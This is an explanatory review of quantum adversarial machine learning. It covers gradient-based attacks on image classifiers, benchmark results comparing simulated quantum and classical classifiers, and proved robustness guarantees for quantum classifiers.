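# Quantum computing in adversarial machine learning: whether it favours defenders or attackers, and for how long

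## What are adversarial attacks, and what is a quantum classifier?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make machine-learning systems fail, and of defences against them. Quantum adversarial machine learning extends this to models that run on quantum computers, which calculate with the physical states of things like trapped ions or superconducting circuits. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lu, Duan and Deng, 2020) traces the older field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers evaded filters by adding innocent text or replacing telltale words with synonyms. The paper also reports attacks on simulated quantum classifiers, which proved vulnerable too. But some later simulations suggest that quantum classifiers resist attackers who have only ordinary computers. To judge whether that resistance would last once attackers had quantum computers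 too, we need some terms from security and physics.

### How an attack works

A classifier assigns one of several labels to an input, such as a photograph. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that the classifier assigns the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

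*Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) lists facial recognition, surveillance and military security systems among the applications where adversarial manipulation could be a serious threat. Researchers have shown that a person wearing specially patterned glasses can make a face recognition system mistake her for someone else. If she only wants to avoid recognition, for example to get past a watch list, this is called a dodging attack, or more generally an untargeted attack. If she wants the system to take her for a particular authorised person, for example to unlock that person's phone, it is called an impersonation attack, or more generally a targeted attack.

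The input is a list of numbers x, such as pixel brightnesses scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker looks for a list of changes δ, each between −ε and ε, such that the classifier gives x + δ a different label from x. The bound ε is the attack strength. In practice the attacker searches for δ using the loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the output of a model with parameters θ moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small on fixed data, while an attack holds θ fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large.

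The cheapest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. A simple model might multiply each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, the usual test collection of handwritten digits, by a weight of size 0.05 and add up the results. Changes of 0.1, with signs matched to the weights, shift the sum by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14. This is why random noise can have little effect on a network's accuracy while a computed change of the same size makes it collapse, as West and colleagues show for a standard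 network on MNIST.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is a small step size, and Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attacker follow a curved loss surface. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is experimental, and they allow that isolated, more damaging points could exist. They also used the procedure to build the best-known defence, adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and adjusts θ to keep the loss small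 on the attacked inputs.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it directly requires θ. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can carry out a white-box attack. An attacker who cannot see inside the model has to use black-box attacks, and two kinds matter most here. In a transfer attack, she trains her own model, computes adversarial examples on it and tries them against the target. In a query attack, she submits inputs to the target and studies its outputs. She can estimate the gradient from how the outputs change, or use them as labels to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and then compute attacks on the surrogate.

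The same network can be much more accurate against some of these attackers than others. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried and more than 95% against black-box and transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless we know what information and access the attacker had.

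An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat, and the field has largely developed through such attacks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes something of an arms race. Several defences inserted a step that has no gradient, or added randomness so that the attacker's estimate of the gradient came out wrong. The adversarial examples still exist under these defences and are only harder to find by the usual formula, so an attacker who knows about the defence can work around it. In the white-box evaluation that the paper cites, only adversarial training withstood the attacks. This is a reason for caution about quantum classifiers. Their outputs are inherently random, so an attack may fail only because the attacker had a poor estimate of the gradient.

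### Why attacks transfer

It is odd that transfer works at all. Two networks with different designs, trained separately, often make the same mistake on the same doctored image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this by the patterns that the networks pick up. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

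E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A fragile feature (their term is "non-robust") helps predict the label but is unreliable under small changes. A cat's ears are plausibly a robust feature. A faint texture that happens to go with cats across a whole dataset may predict the label just as well, but a tiny change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour the ears over the texture.

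One of their experiments tested whether fragile features carry real information. They gave each training image a new target label, perturbed the image slightly until a standard model assigned that label, and stored the image under it. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these images still classified unaltered images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the labels in normal data. Models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that alters these patterns to fool one model will tend to fool another.

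Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this is the only cause, and they cite adversarial examples that exploit no such features. A newer explanation is superposition, the tendency of networks to store more features than they have dimensions, which makes features overlap so that a small change to one also affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a small image network, that suggest superposition is at least one cause. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), transfer rates in synthetic settings rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more alike. The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) presents evidence that adversarial training makes models drop fragile features, leaving fewer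 to store, but it describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. Under both explanations, transfer depends on how much two models have in common, and the hope for quantum classifiers is that they have less in common with ordinary ones.

### From data to label on a quantum computer

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. The state of a qubit is a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the amplitudes a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. Measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|², and it destroys the combination, so estimating these probabilities takes many runs. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is 256 for 8 qubits and about a million for 20. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, that change these amplitudes. Some gates rotate a single qubit through a chosen angle. Others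 entangle pairs of qubits, so that describing each qubit separately no longer describes the state of the whole.

Ordinary data must first get into this form. Pira and Rebentrost (2026), in *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness*, describe the two encodings that matter most here. Amplitude encoding writes the data into the amplitudes themselves, so 256 pixels fit into 8 qubits. The price is a long preparation circuit, whose depth in general grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Angle encoding uses each value as a rotation angle. In its simplest form it takes one qubit per value, which keeps the circuit short and would need 256 qubits for the same image. (Papers also call this qubit encoding or phase encoding.)

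Wendlinger and Tscharke (2024), in *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning*, avoid the extra qubits by feeding the data in repeatedly, a method called data re-uploading. Their tutorial classifier handles 256-pixel images of four simple symbols with 8 qubits and 32 layers of gates. The circuit has 768 rotation angles, so each pixel enters three times, with its own trained weight and offset each time.

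Lu and colleagues built a quantum classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 9s. They shrank each image to 16 × 16 pixels, rescaled the 256 values so that their squares summed to 1, and used them as the amplitudes of 8 qubits. A ninth qubit carried the answer. The circuit then applied ten layers, each of which rotated every qubit through trained angles and entangled them all. Measuring the ninth qubit gave a probability for each digit, and the classifier chose the more probable one. An ordinary computer adjusted the angles to reduce the loss on 11,633 training images, and the classifier reached 98% accuracy on images not used in training. They simulated all of this on conventional processors.

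The gradient attacks work on quantum classifiers with little modification. An iterated white-box attack on a 20-layer version of the same design reduced accuracy to zero in five steps. Wendlinger and Tscharke report a similar result for their four symbols, with ten steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 0.1 cutting accuracy from nearly 100% to about 10%. Quantum classifiers are therefore not generally immune to adversarial attacks, and any protection they offer has to depend on the attacker lacking something the attack needs.

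### A one-qubit example

A single qubit is enough to see an attack succeed. Angle encoding turns a number x into the state cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩. Measurement gives 0 with probability cos²x and 1 with probability sin²x. Score each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and the average over many runs is

cos²x − sin²x = cos 2x

The label is the sign of this average. West and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment on superconducting qubits in which Ren and colleagues also used the sign of a measured average as the label. At x = 0.75 the output is cos 1.5 = +0.071, so the label is positive. Increasing x by 0.05, to 0.80, changes the output to cos 1.6 = −0.029, so the label becomes negative.

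The fast gradient sign method finds this change in one step. The slope of the output, −2 sin 2x, is close to −2 at x = 0.75, so increasing x lowers the output, and with ε = 0.05 the attacker moves the input to 0.80. The attack works because the input was close to the boundary at π/4 ≈ 0.785. An input of 0.30, where the output is +0.825, would need a change of nearly 0.49. Inputs near the boundary are also harder for whoever runs the classifier, who needs roughly 800 runs to tell an output of +0.071 from zero with reasonable confidence, and about 4,700 for −0.029.

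An attacker can obtain that slope in two ways. The first is to differentiate the formula cos 2x, which reproduces the circuit's output exactly and so makes the circuit classically simulable. The second requires access to the hardware but not the formula. The attacker runs the circuit at x + π/4 and at x − π/4 and subtracts the second output from the first, which gives the slope exactly apart from measurement noise. The choice hardly matters for one qubit, but a general simulation of n qubits has to track 2ⁿ amplitudes, so for a large enough circuit, running the hardware may be the attacker's only option.

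### The attacker's computer and the attacker's reach

Mądry and colleagues distinguish an attacker's power to manipulate the input, which they describe by the set of permitted changes, from the computing power she uses to find δ. Discussions of quantum attacks tend to conflate the two. Mądry and colleagues compare the assumption about computing power to the one made in cryptography, where a designer assumes an opponent with limited computing time.

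The woman with the patterned glasses controls only the frames. A quantum computer might find her a better pattern, but it would not let her change anything else in the camera's view. An insider who can edit the video feed could alter far more of the image, and may need only a laptop. West and colleagues mention another physical attack, stickers on road signs, and OpenAI has pointed to research on adversarial images printed on ordinary paper. The ε bound describes physical attacks poorly because it lets an attacker change every pixel a little, whereas glasses change a few pixels a lot. A security officer therefore cannot use a robustness figure measured at some ε to judge directly how a camera would fare.

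An attacker could also try to disturb the qubits themselves. Lu and colleagues note that arbitrary changes to the quantum state would take complicated, very precise operations across the whole register. Rotating each qubit separately by a small amount is easier to do in a laboratory but less effective. In their simulation, the classifier still labelled about 14% of images correctly after six steps of this attack, even though the states had by then been heavily altered. Either method requires access to the defender's machine, which would be a more serious security problem than a misclassified image.

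For classifiers that take in ordinary data, the limit ε on how much the attacker can change an input can stay fixed while her computer changes. Pira and Rebentrost propose asking whether a quantum advantage in robustness persists against an adversary who is also quantum. A durable advantage is a defensive gain that remains after the attacker obtains the defender's hardware or a classical substitute for it, such as a surrogate model on an ordinary computer that imitates the quantum model well enough to help her attack it. Suppose, with invented figures, that at a given ε an ordinary classifier keeps 50% accuracy whichever computer the attacker uses, while a quantum classifier keeps 80% against a classical attacker and 55% against a quantum-equipped one. The quantum classifier starts with a gain of 30 percentage points, of which at most 5 are durable.

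## Why would a quantum classifier resist an attacker who has only ordinary computers?

The evidence for such a starting gain comes mainly from simulations by a team at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West, Erfani and colleagues (2022) altered images to fool either ordinary classifiers or simulated quantum ones, then tested each set on the other kind. Images altered to fool the ordinary classifiers mostly failed against the quantum ones, but images altered to fool the quantum classifiers also fooled the ordinary ones. The argument that quantum computing gives its first users an advantage grew out of this result.

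### How the benchmark worked

Most earlier work on attacking quantum classifiers had used shrunken images or problems with only two labels. West and colleagues used full-size images from four standard collections. The models chose among all ten labels for the digits in MNIST and for the small grey pictures of clothing in FMNIST. The team kept only the ships and trucks from CIFAR, to limit the computing needed. For Celeb-A, a collection of face photographs, the models decided whether the person had black hair.

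The quantum classifiers took in each image by amplitude encoding. The 784 values of a 28 × 28 grey image fit into the 1,024 amplitudes of 10 qubits, and the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image fit into the 4,096 amplitudes of 12 qubits. Trained layers then rotated and entangled the qubits, much as in the circuit of Lu and colleagues. After the last layer, the classifier measured one qubit per label and chose the label whose qubit had the highest average measurement result. The two main quantum variational classifiers, QVC200 and QVC500, had 200 and 500 layers.

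For comparison they trained ConvNet, a small convolutional network with about a million adjustable parameters, and ResNet18, which has about ten million. The 10-qubit QVC200 has 6,000. On unaltered images the four models had these accuracies:

| Dataset | ConvNet | ResNet18 | QVC200 | QVC500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten digits) | 100% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| FMNIST (ten kinds of clothing) | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
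| CIFAR (ship or truck) | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Celeb-A (black hair or not) | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

The quantum classifiers were less accurate on every dataset. With test sets of 250 images, the margin of error at an accuracy of 80% is about five percentage points, so the small gaps on Celeb-A may be due to chance, but the gaps on FMNIST are too large for that. The lower accuracy matters because a model can gain robustness by giving up accuracy. For example, no attack could change the output of a classifier that labelled every image a shirt, but that classifier would be right only about shirts.

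The team then made white-box attacks on ConvNet and QVC200 at a range of strengths. They used the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a set of attacks that needs no manual tuning. For each dataset, they attacked 250 test images and also tested the other models on the altered images, as a transfer attack.

### Which attacks transferred

West and colleagues plot accuracy against attack strength, ε, and the curves look much alike for all three attack methods. ConvNet and ResNet18 both lost accuracy quickly as ε grew, although their designs are quite different. QVC200 held up far better, keeping what West and colleagues describe as reasonable accuracy even at strengths of around 0.2 and above. Attacks this strong can alter an image substantially, since an ε of 0.2 lets the attacker shift each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white, or 51 of the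 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

When West and colleagues attacked QVC200 directly, its accuracy fell sharply too. The same doctored images fooled both ordinary networks and QVC500, though attacks transferred less readily between the two quantum models than between the two ordinary ones. The team suggests this may be because the two quantum circuits share a design. That explanation is hard to follow, since models with more in common should be easier to fool with the same image. *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (2024) later tried transfer attacks between quantum models of different designs.

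Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, simulated 8-qubit classifiers that identify a radio signal's modulation, the way it carries data. On a three-label task, an attack computed on the quantum classifier cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.7% to 43.4%. The quantum classifier had a lower initial accuracy, 81.2%, but it stayed fairly level under attacks computed on the ordinary network. *Quantum Transfer Learning with Adversarial Robustness for Classification of High-Resolution Image Datasets* (2024), however, describes earlier work in which attacks computed on ordinary classifiers did fool quantum ones.

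### Why only one way?

West and colleagues note that one might have expected attacks to fail in both directions, because if quantum and classical models learn different features, an attack designed for one should miss the features learned by the other. To explain the difference between the two directions, they displayed the perturbations δ as pictures.

At ε = 0.1, the perturbations computed on ConvNet and ResNet18 are fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to a person, while those computed on the quantum classifier have recognisable content. They fill in the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers, add sleeves to a T-shirt, remove sleeves from another garment, and lighten or darken the hair in a picture of a face. If the attacker made these changes strong enough, a human viewer would also find the original label wrong.

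Their explanation is that ordinary networks depend heavily on fragile features, in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, while quantum classifiers depend more on meaningful shapes. An attack on the fragile features does little to a model that hardly uses them. An attack on the shape of a garment can hurt both kinds of model, presumably because ordinary networks use shape too.

Two weighted sums with invented weights reproduce this behaviour. Suppose a "shape" model multiplies each of 784 pixels by +0.05 or −0.05, following some large outline. A "mixed" model starts with the same weights but adds +0.1 or −0.1 to each weight, following a fine pattern unrelated to the outline. An attacker with ε = 0.1 who targets the mixed model matches the signs of its weights, which are the signs of the fine pattern at every pixel because 0.1 outweighs 0.05. She shifts the mixed model's output by about 7.8, but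 on the shape model her changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.14. If she targets the shape model instead, she shifts its output by 3.92, as in the earlier example with weights of this size. She also shifts the mixed model's output by roughly 3.92, because it contains the same outline. If each model needs a shift of 3 to change its answer, only the attack on the shape model transfers.

This example requires only that one model rely on a subset of the features the other uses, and neither model has to be quantum. Adversarial training can push an ordinary network towards relying on such a subset. When West and colleagues trained ConvNets on attacked images, the networks kept high accuracy against attacks computed on QVC200. Perturbations computed on these networks also showed hints of the large-scale structure found in the quantum ones. The striking contrast in the benchmark is therefore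 between quantum classifiers and ordinary networks with no defence, and an ordinary defender can already weaken quantum-made attacks.

Adversarial training helped the quantum classifiers much less. It hardly changed how well QVC200 resisted attacks from ConvNet, perhaps because ordinary training had already led QVC200 to similar features. It improved accuracy under white-box attacks on the quantum model itself, though not to its original level, and barely helped against attacks transferred from QVC500.

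The benchmark also can't tell us whether quantum mechanics is the cause. ConvNet has about 170 times as many parameters as QVC200, and its convolutional layers scan for small local patterns, which the circuits have no special machinery to do. The quantum classifier also has a simple mathematical form. Amplitude encoding divides the list of pixel values x by its length, the gates multiply the result by a matrix, and the measurement adds and subtracts squared amplitudes. The score for label k is therefore

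zₖ(x) = xᵀAₖx / xᵀx

where Aₖ is a matrix that depends only on the trained circuit. In words, the score is a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixel values, divided by the sum of their squares. A fair control would be an ordinary model of similar size and form, and neither ConvNet nor ResNet18 is one. Deeper circuits didn't help much either. Going as far as 1,000 layers had a limited effect on both accuracy and robustness, and West and colleagues suspect that this general-purpose circuit design suits images poorly.

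Their reading of the perturbations also fits poorly with a later paper from the group, *Drastic Circuit Depth Reductions with Preserved Adversarial Robustness by Approximate Encoding* (West, Nakhl and colleagues, 2023). The group gave quantum classifiers rough encodings of the same kinds of image, some of which bore little resemblance to the originals. The classifiers lost little accuracy, and they resisted transferred attacks slightly better than before because the encoding errors overwhelmed the attacker's careful changes. But West and colleagues attribute the accuracy to subtle, high-frequency correlations in the data, and they note the irony that other researchers blame reliance on such correlations for adversarial examples. If quantum classifiers can work this way, the sleeves and trouser legs may not be a reliable guide to what they learn in general.

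### Catching an attack by comparing answers

If an attack fools an ordinary network but not a quantum classifier, the two will give different labels. West and colleagues propose running both models on every input and treating any disagreement as a sign of attack. They tested this on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked FMNIST images, with a mixture of attack types and strengths. ConvNet and QVC500 disagreed on 736 of the attacked images and gave false alarms on 227 of the clean ones. With ResNet18 in place of ConvNet, the figures were 795 and 234.

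They describe the detector as a concept that needs a more accurate quantum classifier, and their accuracy figures support this. If one model is right on 93.2% of unaltered images and the other on 74%, the two must disagree on at least 19.2% of those images, which accounts for most of the 22.7% false alarm rate. At that rate, the detector would be of little use where attacks are rare. If an attacker altered one image in a hundred, a batch of 10,000 would produce about 74 correct alarms and 2,247 false ones.

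Better accuracy would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would still miss any attack that leads both models to the same wrong label. An attacker with a quantum model is better able to produce such an attack, since attacks made with a quantum model can fool both kinds of classifier.

### The asymmetry argument

West and Erfani (2023), in *Using quantum computing to protect AI from attack*, explain the central idea for general readers. Attacks exploit the features that a model uses, and ordinary computers have no access to the features that generic quantum models use. Combined with the benchmark's results, this gives an argument with five premises:

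1. An adversarial example works by changing features on which the target model relies.
2. A large quantum classifier relies on features that ordinary computers cannot compute in practice, which West and colleagues call "classically intractable".
3. An attacker who has only ordinary computers and cannot see inside the quantum classifier must compute her attack on an ordinary model, so she can aim only at features that ordinary computers can compute.
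4. Changing those features leaves the quantum classifier's own features mostly intact.
5. An attack computed on a quantum classifier changes features on which ordinary models rely.

While only one side has a capable quantum computer, that side can resist the other's attacks and fool the other's ordinary models.

The benchmark directly supports the one-way transfer but gives almost no support to the claim about intractable features. West and colleagues simulated every quantum classifier in it on ordinary computers, without noise for the main results. An ordinary computer can easily simulate 10 qubits, so an attacker who knew QVC200's parameters could have computed the same attacks they did. Ordinary computers could compute QVC200's features, so intractability doesn't explain why it resisted ConvNet's attacks. West and colleagues expect the two kinds of model to differ more drastically in large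 future circuits, but nobody could test that prediction in 2022.

In a small hardware test that adds only a little evidence, the group ran 5-qubit classifiers on an IBM quantum computer to tell squares from crosses in 8 × 8 images. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (Nakhl, West and Usman, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 95% on clean images and 66.8% on attacked ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The team computed the attack on ConvNet at ε = 0.1. The earlier paper had found that the quantum models resisted this attack better than the ordinary networks did. But five qubits are even easier to simulate than ten.

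The attacker may also have options that the argument doesn't cover, such as querying the defender's quantum classifier to find inputs that fool it, which requires no quantum hardware of her own. West and colleagues mention query access when they describe black-box attacks, but they tested only attacks that were built with white-box access to some model and then transferred to another.

The quantum features that best defend a classifier may also be the least useful for attacking ordinary ones. In their 2023 review, West and colleagues suggest that quantum features need not improve classification to be useful, because being different may be enough to protect a classifier from attacks computed on ordinary models. But in the benchmark, the quantum-made attacks seem to have transferred because they changed things like sleeves and hair, which ordinary networks can detect. If a future quantum classifier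 relied on features that no ordinary network could detect, an attack aimed only at those features would have no obvious reason to fool an ordinary network. A large quantum computer might then protect its owner's classifiers without giving her better attacks on anyone else's.

### An advantage for whoever is early

The researchers recognised that the asymmetry could help attackers as well as defenders. In the benchmark paper, they leave the vulnerability of quantum classifiers to quantum attacks for future work, and hope for a form of adversarial training that would protect against attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. According to the 2023 review, attacks computed on an ordinary model "may struggle to fool a quantum model", and resistance to every attack an opponent could compute on ordinary machines could be a powerful advantage for early adopters.

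When the review came out in May 2023, Muhammad Usman, who supervised both projects, wrote in The Conversation that quantum computing was a potential "double-edged sword" for the security of machine learning, because an adversary with access to early quantum computers would be a significant threat. One example he gave of an attack in the physical world was a uniform that makes a drone's software mistake soldiers for part of the landscape. On CSIRO's website, Trend and Usman (2023) describe a competitive advantage for early adopters but also warn of very powerful attacks generated with quantum computers. They note that the Australian Army funded the research through its Quantum Technology Challenge.

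By January 2026 members of the group were describing a narrower benefit. Nakhl and colleagues describe a possible niche in applications where security matters most and quantum devices are still too scarce for an attacker to train her own quantum model. They leave open whether any advantage remains once attackers have quantum devices or know how the defender encodes the data.

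## Which protections have been proved, and do they depend on the attacker's hardware?

An early theorem on quantum classifiers favoured attackers. Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, proved that when the input is a random quantum state of n qubits, the smallest change that causes a misclassification shrinks as 2⁻ⁿ, halving with each added qubit. The result holds for any classifier that mislabels some fixed share of states, regardless of its circuit or training. Later proofs offer protection, but only for particular kinds of data, encoding and attack.

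### Why random states are easy to disturb

The cause is a geometric fact called concentration of measure. On a globe, the band within a tenth of a radius of the equatorial plane covers 10% of the surface. In higher dimensions, the same band covers much more. A ten-qubit state has 1,024 complex amplitudes, so it is a point on a sphere in 2,048 dimensions. On that sphere, the band covers more than 99.99% of the surface. A similar result holds for any boundary that cuts the surface in half, including one between two labels, so almost every random state is close to a state with the other label.

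Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of random states, and its owner will accept an attacker succeeding on at most a share R. Let D be the distance between the operations that prepare the original state and the altered one. Liu and Wittek show that she must keep the attacker's changes within

D² < (4/2ⁿ) · ln(2 / (μ(1 − R)))

With μ = 5% and R = 50%, D has to stay below 0.13 for ten qubits and below 0.004 for twenty. This limit shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits n, as the square root of 2⁻ⁿ. Liu and Wittek also express the limit in terms of the overlap between the two states, which gives the 2⁻ⁿ scaling that later papers quote.

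They then ask how much testing it would take to detect such small changes. If the classifier's owner orders her quantum states from a supplier she doesn't trust, she can test some of the copies before using the rest. By their formula, at ten qubits and with the same μ and R, she would have to test about 140 billion copies to keep the chance of a failed test to 10%. That much testing could cancel any speed-up that made the quantum classifier attractive. An owner who encodes ordinary photographs on her own machine doesn't have this problem, because she prepares the states herself.

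Nobody needs to classify random states, though. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) looks at data more like photographs. A generative model can turn a short list of random numbers into a realistic picture, and a small change to the numbers makes a small change to the picture. If the data arise in this way and each pixel sets the angle of its own qubit, robustness falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of qubits. Going from 10 qubits to 20 then reduces robustness by 29%, compared with a factor of about 1,000 for random states.

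This result by Liao and colleagues removes one reason for pessimism, but it doesn't guarantee that any classifier is robust. They proved an upper limit on robustness, and a particular classifier could fall far below it. They also left out amplitude encoding, which the Melbourne benchmark used.

### A guarantee against weak attacks

Some members of the Melbourne group later proved robustness guarantees. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (Dowling, West and colleagues, 2024) considers weak attacks, which change every input value slightly; local attacks, which change a few values a lot; and universal attacks, which apply the same change to every input.

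Their theorem on weak attacks applies to any classifier whose label is the sign of a measured average y between −1 and +1. If an attack moves the encoded state by a distance of less than |y|, the label stays the same. The gates of a circuit preserve the distance between two states, and noise can only reduce it. A measurement of this kind can't turn two states at distance s into averages that differ by more than s. So an attacker who wants to flip the sign of y has to move the state by at least |y|. For two noise-free states ψ and φ, the distance is

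2√(1 − |⟨ψ|φ⟩|²)

which runs from 0 for identical states to 2 for perfectly distinguishable ones.

In the one-qubit example, an input of 0.75 gave an output of 0.071, so the theorem protects every state within 0.071 of the original. This is also the distance to the boundary at π/4. The attack that changed the input to 0.80 moved the state by 0.100, outside the protected range. An input of 0.30 gave an output of 0.825, and the boundary is 0.933 away, so the protected range ends a little before the boundary.

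Small changes to many pixels add up. If the attacker shifts each of N values by ε, an angle-encoded state moves by about 2√N · ε. For a 784-pixel image, √N is 28, so the theorem guarantees protection only up to an ε of about 0.018 when the classifier's output is 1, the largest possible, and about 0.009 when it is 0.5. The attacks in the Melbourne benchmark used an ε of up to 0.2 and beyond.

Amplitude encoding avoids this growth because it divides the image by its length. If all 784 pixels are around 0.5, the image has length about 14. Changing every pixel by 0.1 adds a vector of length 2.8, a fifth of the original, and moves the state by at most 0.4. In an image with a hundred times as many pixels, both lengths would be ten times greater, so the state would move no further. The guarantee therefore covers ε = 0.1 wherever the classifier's output is larger than 0.4. Mostly black images get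 less protection because they are shorter, so the same ε moves their states further.

Outputs may not be that large. For a random ten-qubit state, the typical output is only about 0.03, but Dowling and colleagues argue that training produces much larger outputs on the data that matter. They conclude that if the average output in the correct direction exceeds 0.5 on a training set of at least T log T examples, where T is the number of trainable two-qubit gates, new inputs will very probably keep the correct label when an attack moves their states by less than 0.25. But many individual outputs can be well below the average. A classifier with an output of 0.2 on 60% of images and 0.95 on the rest also averages 0.5, and the theorem protects most of its images only against attacks that move their states by up to 0.2.

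It is also unclear how much of this guarantee is specific to quantum computers. The protection follows from the formula for an amplitude-encoding classifier's score, xᵀAx / xᵀx from the previous section, and the bounds on A, so an ordinary computer evaluating the same formula gives the same protection. The defender needs quantum hardware only when the circuit is too large to simulate. Dowling and colleagues say their guarantees do not apply to classical machine learning, and they are right that a typical neural network has no such limit on how fast its output can change.

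### Local attacks and scrambling

The patterned glasses are roughly a local attack. With amplitude encoding, the theorem on weak attacks still helps, because a few pixels make up only a small part of the state. Dowling and colleagues estimate that the state moves in proportion to the share of pixels the attacker changes, but the overlap formula they start from gives the square root of that share, which is much worse for the defender. If the frames cover 5% of the image and change those pixels by about as much as a typical pixel value, the state moves by about 0.4 rather than 0.05, so only fairly confident classifications would be safe.

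With angle encoding, changing a single value can turn its qubit into a perfectly distinguishable state, at the maximum distance of 2, so the theorem on weak attacks gives no protection. Dowling and colleagues turn instead to how the circuit spreads information. A circuit scrambles if a disturbance to one qubit spreads to all the others. If a circuit scrambles very little, a change to one pixel's qubit may never reach the qubit that the classifier measures. They prove that

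P(|y − y′| ≥ δ) ≤ C / ((2ⁿ + 1)δ²)

where y′ is the output after the attack. C is a quantity from many-body physics, the out-of-time-order correlator, which here measures how strongly the attacker's operation interferes with the final measurement. If C is close to zero, the attack will rarely change the output by enough to matter.

The proof assumes that the encoded inputs behave like random states, which Dowling and colleagues acknowledge will not hold in general. They also cite evidence that trained circuits tend to scramble, so C may rarely be small in practice. A circuit that keeps most pixels from affecting the measured qubit can't use those pixels to recognise the image, so I expect this kind of protection to reduce accuracy.

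### Universal attacks and chaos

If a single change fooled a classifier on every input, an attacker could work it out once and reuse it. *Recent advances for quantum classifiers* (2021) describes work by Gong and Deng on these changes, called universal perturbations, for quantum classifiers. Dowling and colleagues accept that they exist, but argue that an attacker who can alter only the ordinary data may be unable to apply them.

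With angle encoding, changing a pixel rotates that pixel's own qubit, so everything the attacker does amounts to a set of separate rotations. To reverse every label she needs the equivalent of flipping the measured qubit at the end of the circuit. Tracing that flip backwards through the circuit gives the operation that she would have to apply to the input qubits. In a circuit that Dowling and colleagues call chaotic, this operation becomes more and more entangling as the circuit gets deeper, and separate rotations can't reproduce it. They bound the gap G between the operation and the closest set of separate rotations:

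1 − e^(−S/2) ≤ G ≤ 1 − e^(−nS)

S is an entropy that measures how entangling the operation is. If S is 0, G is also 0, and separate rotations are enough for the attack. If S is 4, G is at least 0.86.

Chaos in this sense is a stronger condition than scrambling. Circuits made only of Clifford gates, a restricted set, can scramble without being chaotic, and Dowling and colleagues prove that a universal attack on them exists. A defender who uses angle encoding must choose between protection against local attacks, which requires a circuit that scrambles little, and protection against universal attacks, which requires a chaotic circuit and therefore a lot of scrambling.

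The protection against universal attacks also rests partly on a conjecture. The theorem covers only attacks that reverse every output while keeping its exact size, whereas a real attacker only needs to change the signs. Being far from one universal attack also doesn't rule out being close to another. Dowling and colleagues conjecture that no universal attack of this kind works against a sufficiently chaotic circuit, and support this with simulations. They trained attacks on 32,000 inputs against random circuits of up to 34 layers and tested them on another 10,000. Success fell sharply with depth, and on circuits of more than six qubits the attacks ended up no better than random changes.

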